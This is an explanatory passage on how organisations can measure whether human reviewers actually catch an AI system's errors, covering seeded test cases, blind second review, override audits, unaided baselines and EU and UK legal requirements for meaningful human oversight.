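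Reviewers may also learn to spot the planted cases. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a representative sample of projected images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artefacts and 26% showed unrealistic scenarios. Planted AI verdicts could also be recognisable, for example from an out-of-date address or a reason written in an unusual style. Reviewers could then score well by spotting the tests.

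Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system announces that it inserted nothing. They recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats. In a security operations centre, the nearest equivalent is a simulated attack that analysts receive through the normal channels without knowing it is a test.

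### Blind second review

Seeded errors can only be mistakes that somebody thought of. To find the mistakes the AI actually makes, an organisation can take a random sample of finished items and ask a second person to judge them without seeing the AI's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include items that software closed without showing them to anyone.

Hiding the earlier answers matters because the AI's verdict could mislead both reviewers in the same way. This may be why working in pairs didn't help Skitka's students.

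The second reviewer will also make mistakes, and these can badly distort the result when the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 400 items, and the second reviewer is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the AI is. The second reviewer will disagree with 19 of the AI's 20 errors, but also with 19 of its 380 correct verdicts. Half of these 38 apparent AI errors will be the second reviewer's own mistakes, so a third person or a small panel has to settle the disagreements.

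Even a panel won't find the errors that fool both the AI and the second reviewer, because nobody disagrees about those. If the first reviewer tends to miss the same errors, the measured catch rate will be too high. Seeded errors don't have this problem because the organisation knows the answers in advance, so the two methods work well together. An audit can also reveal new kinds of mistake, which the team can use to make more realistic seeds.

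### Which overrides were right?

Splitting overrides by whether the AI was right shows whether reviewers are improving its work, which the override rate alone doesn't show. For yes-or-no verdicts, a reviewer changes the result only by overriding the AI. The human contribution is therefore the number of overrides that corrected a mistake minus the number that created one, and an organisation can estimate it by auditing only the overrides.

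Auditing only the overrides takes much less work than auditing a random sample of all items. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of items, and reviewers catch 70% of its errors but wrongly override 2% of its correct verdicts. They remove a net 1.6 errors per hundred items. A random audit of 400 items would estimate that figure with a margin of about 2.3, so it couldn't show whether the reviewers did more good than harm. An audit of 100 overrides would find about 65 right and 35 wrong, which is a net 30 errors removed, give or take 19. That audit would show that the reviewers did more good than harm, with a quarter as many second reviews.

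The second reviewer should also see some approved items, or they will know that somebody disputed every verdict in the sample. The organisation should also count false alarms and missed attacks separately. A team that mostly overrides false alarms is useful, but it may still be missing attacks that the AI labels harmless.

An audit of overrides can't measure missed errors, because the reviewer approved the items that contained them. A reviewer who overrides the AI twice a month and is right both times has a perfect record in this audit, but may have missed a hundred errors. Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires seeding known errors or auditing approved items.

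### Keeping some items free of the AI

An organisation can also withhold the AI's verdict on a small random share of items. This shows how well its reviewers can still work without the AI, which matters during an outage or if the AI starts to fail. It also gives the other measures a baseline. Bono, for example, needed the unaided group in the phishing trial to tell whether analysts missed attacks because of the agent's wrong verdicts or because the emails were hard.

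Unaided accuracy can fall because reviewers have lost skill or because the work has become harder. Including some items of known difficulty would help to distinguish these causes. An organisation also needs roughly 700 unaided items in each period to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. A team of analysts that handled 200 alerts a day and judged 5% of them unaided would take about 70 working days to collect that many.

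Reviewers take longer on items where the AI's verdict is hidden, and they lose whatever protection the AI gave them. The organisation can recover some of that protection by comparing the reviewer's answer with the hidden verdict before acting on the answer, and sending any disagreement to another person. The comparison also checks the AI against a reviewer who hasn't seen its verdict.

A good result on unaided items shows that reviewers can check, but not that they do so when the AI gives a verdict. Reviewers may look harder at unaided items because they can see there is no verdict to rely on. Seeded errors test whether they still check when they could simply agree with the AI.

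### What the law requires

European and British law requires human involvement in many automated decisions, but the main rules do not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, bars platforms from leaving moderation complaints to software alone and requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions. It does not specify how long staff must spend on a complaint or what share of mistakes they must find, and software can still make the original decision alone.

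The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if the effects are legal or similarly significant. It makes exceptions for some contracts, for consent and for decisions that the law authorises. In guidance from 2017, European data protection authorities rejected a literal reading under which the right could disappear as soon as an employee clicks "approve". *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) explains that the guidance requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

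The EU's Court of Justice later considered how much the software's output determines the result, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the automated one, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. A lender whose staff almost never depart from the score might therefore be making automated decisions in the legal sense. But near-total agreement could also mean that the staff check carefully and the score is usually right. Seeded errors could help to distinguish careful checking from routine acceptance.

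Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes a similar idea law. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). The Act also allows more solely automated decisions than before, as long as people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, but it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data.

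The EU's AI Act addresses the psychology of review more directly than any other law. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

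These duties don't apply yet. In 2026 the European Union postponed them from August of that year, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes education and credit scoring but not content moderation, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by certain product-safety laws.

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but they doubt that awareness of it is the right target. A provider might treat the duty to raise awareness as an instruction to print a warning, which was not enough to prevent the bias in Skitka's students. The duty also falls on the provider, who designs the screen, whereas the employer controls the workload and training. A separate article requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary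 competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers and employers should both have to take effective measures against the bias, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

Enforcing such a duty would be difficult. One bad decision doesn't prove automation bias, since people also make mistakes for other reasons. A court would need to see a pattern of decisions and know what the right answers were. Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at timestamps for signs of inattention. Records of seeded errors would be better evidence than timestamps, because the time a reviewer takes doesn't reliably show how careful they were. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for bias could be the "gold standard", but think lawmakers are unlikely to require it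 for every high-risk system.

### Can a duty of human review make things worse?

Ben Green (2021) argues that rules like these can do harm. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them. Green also concluded that requiring it anyway makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. For example, a welfare agency could defend an unreliable fraud detector by saying that an official makes every final decision, and then blame the official when a decision is wrong.

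Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve this justification and evidence through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm.

Laux agrees with much of this, and adds that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Rotating auditors, for example, would make them less dependent on the companies they audit, though new auditors would have less experience. Laux also notes that people initially trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved, which makes ineffective oversight more dangerous. But he sees a limit to Green's demand for evidence. An agency can count deaths and injuries, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a written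 justification may suggest more certainty than exists. Seeded errors have the same limit, because a hiring department may not agree on which recommendations are unfair, while a security team can simply plant a break-in labelled harmless.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the criticism but says that researchers have neglected the more basic question of when human oversight is effective. The experiments on assisted review give some support to this framing. Law students found more defects in court files with an assistant than without one, while testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed them. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. His second claim still holds, because a rule that only requires a reviewer to be present protects bad arrangements as well as good ones.

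Human review has purposes besides accuracy, and Laux mentions legitimacy, accountability and dignity. Someone refused a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person who can change the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify a review in which the official has 20 seconds and no practical power to disagree.

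The evidence Green wants would not be hard to collect for errors with a known answer. Before using an algorithm on real applicants, an agency could plant 100 wrong verdicts in a trial and measure the share its officials catch, to within about ten percentage points. The trial would probably overstate the catch rate somewhat, because errors would be more common in it than in real work. If officials still caught only a third of the errors, the agency would have to explain why their approval should count as a safeguard.
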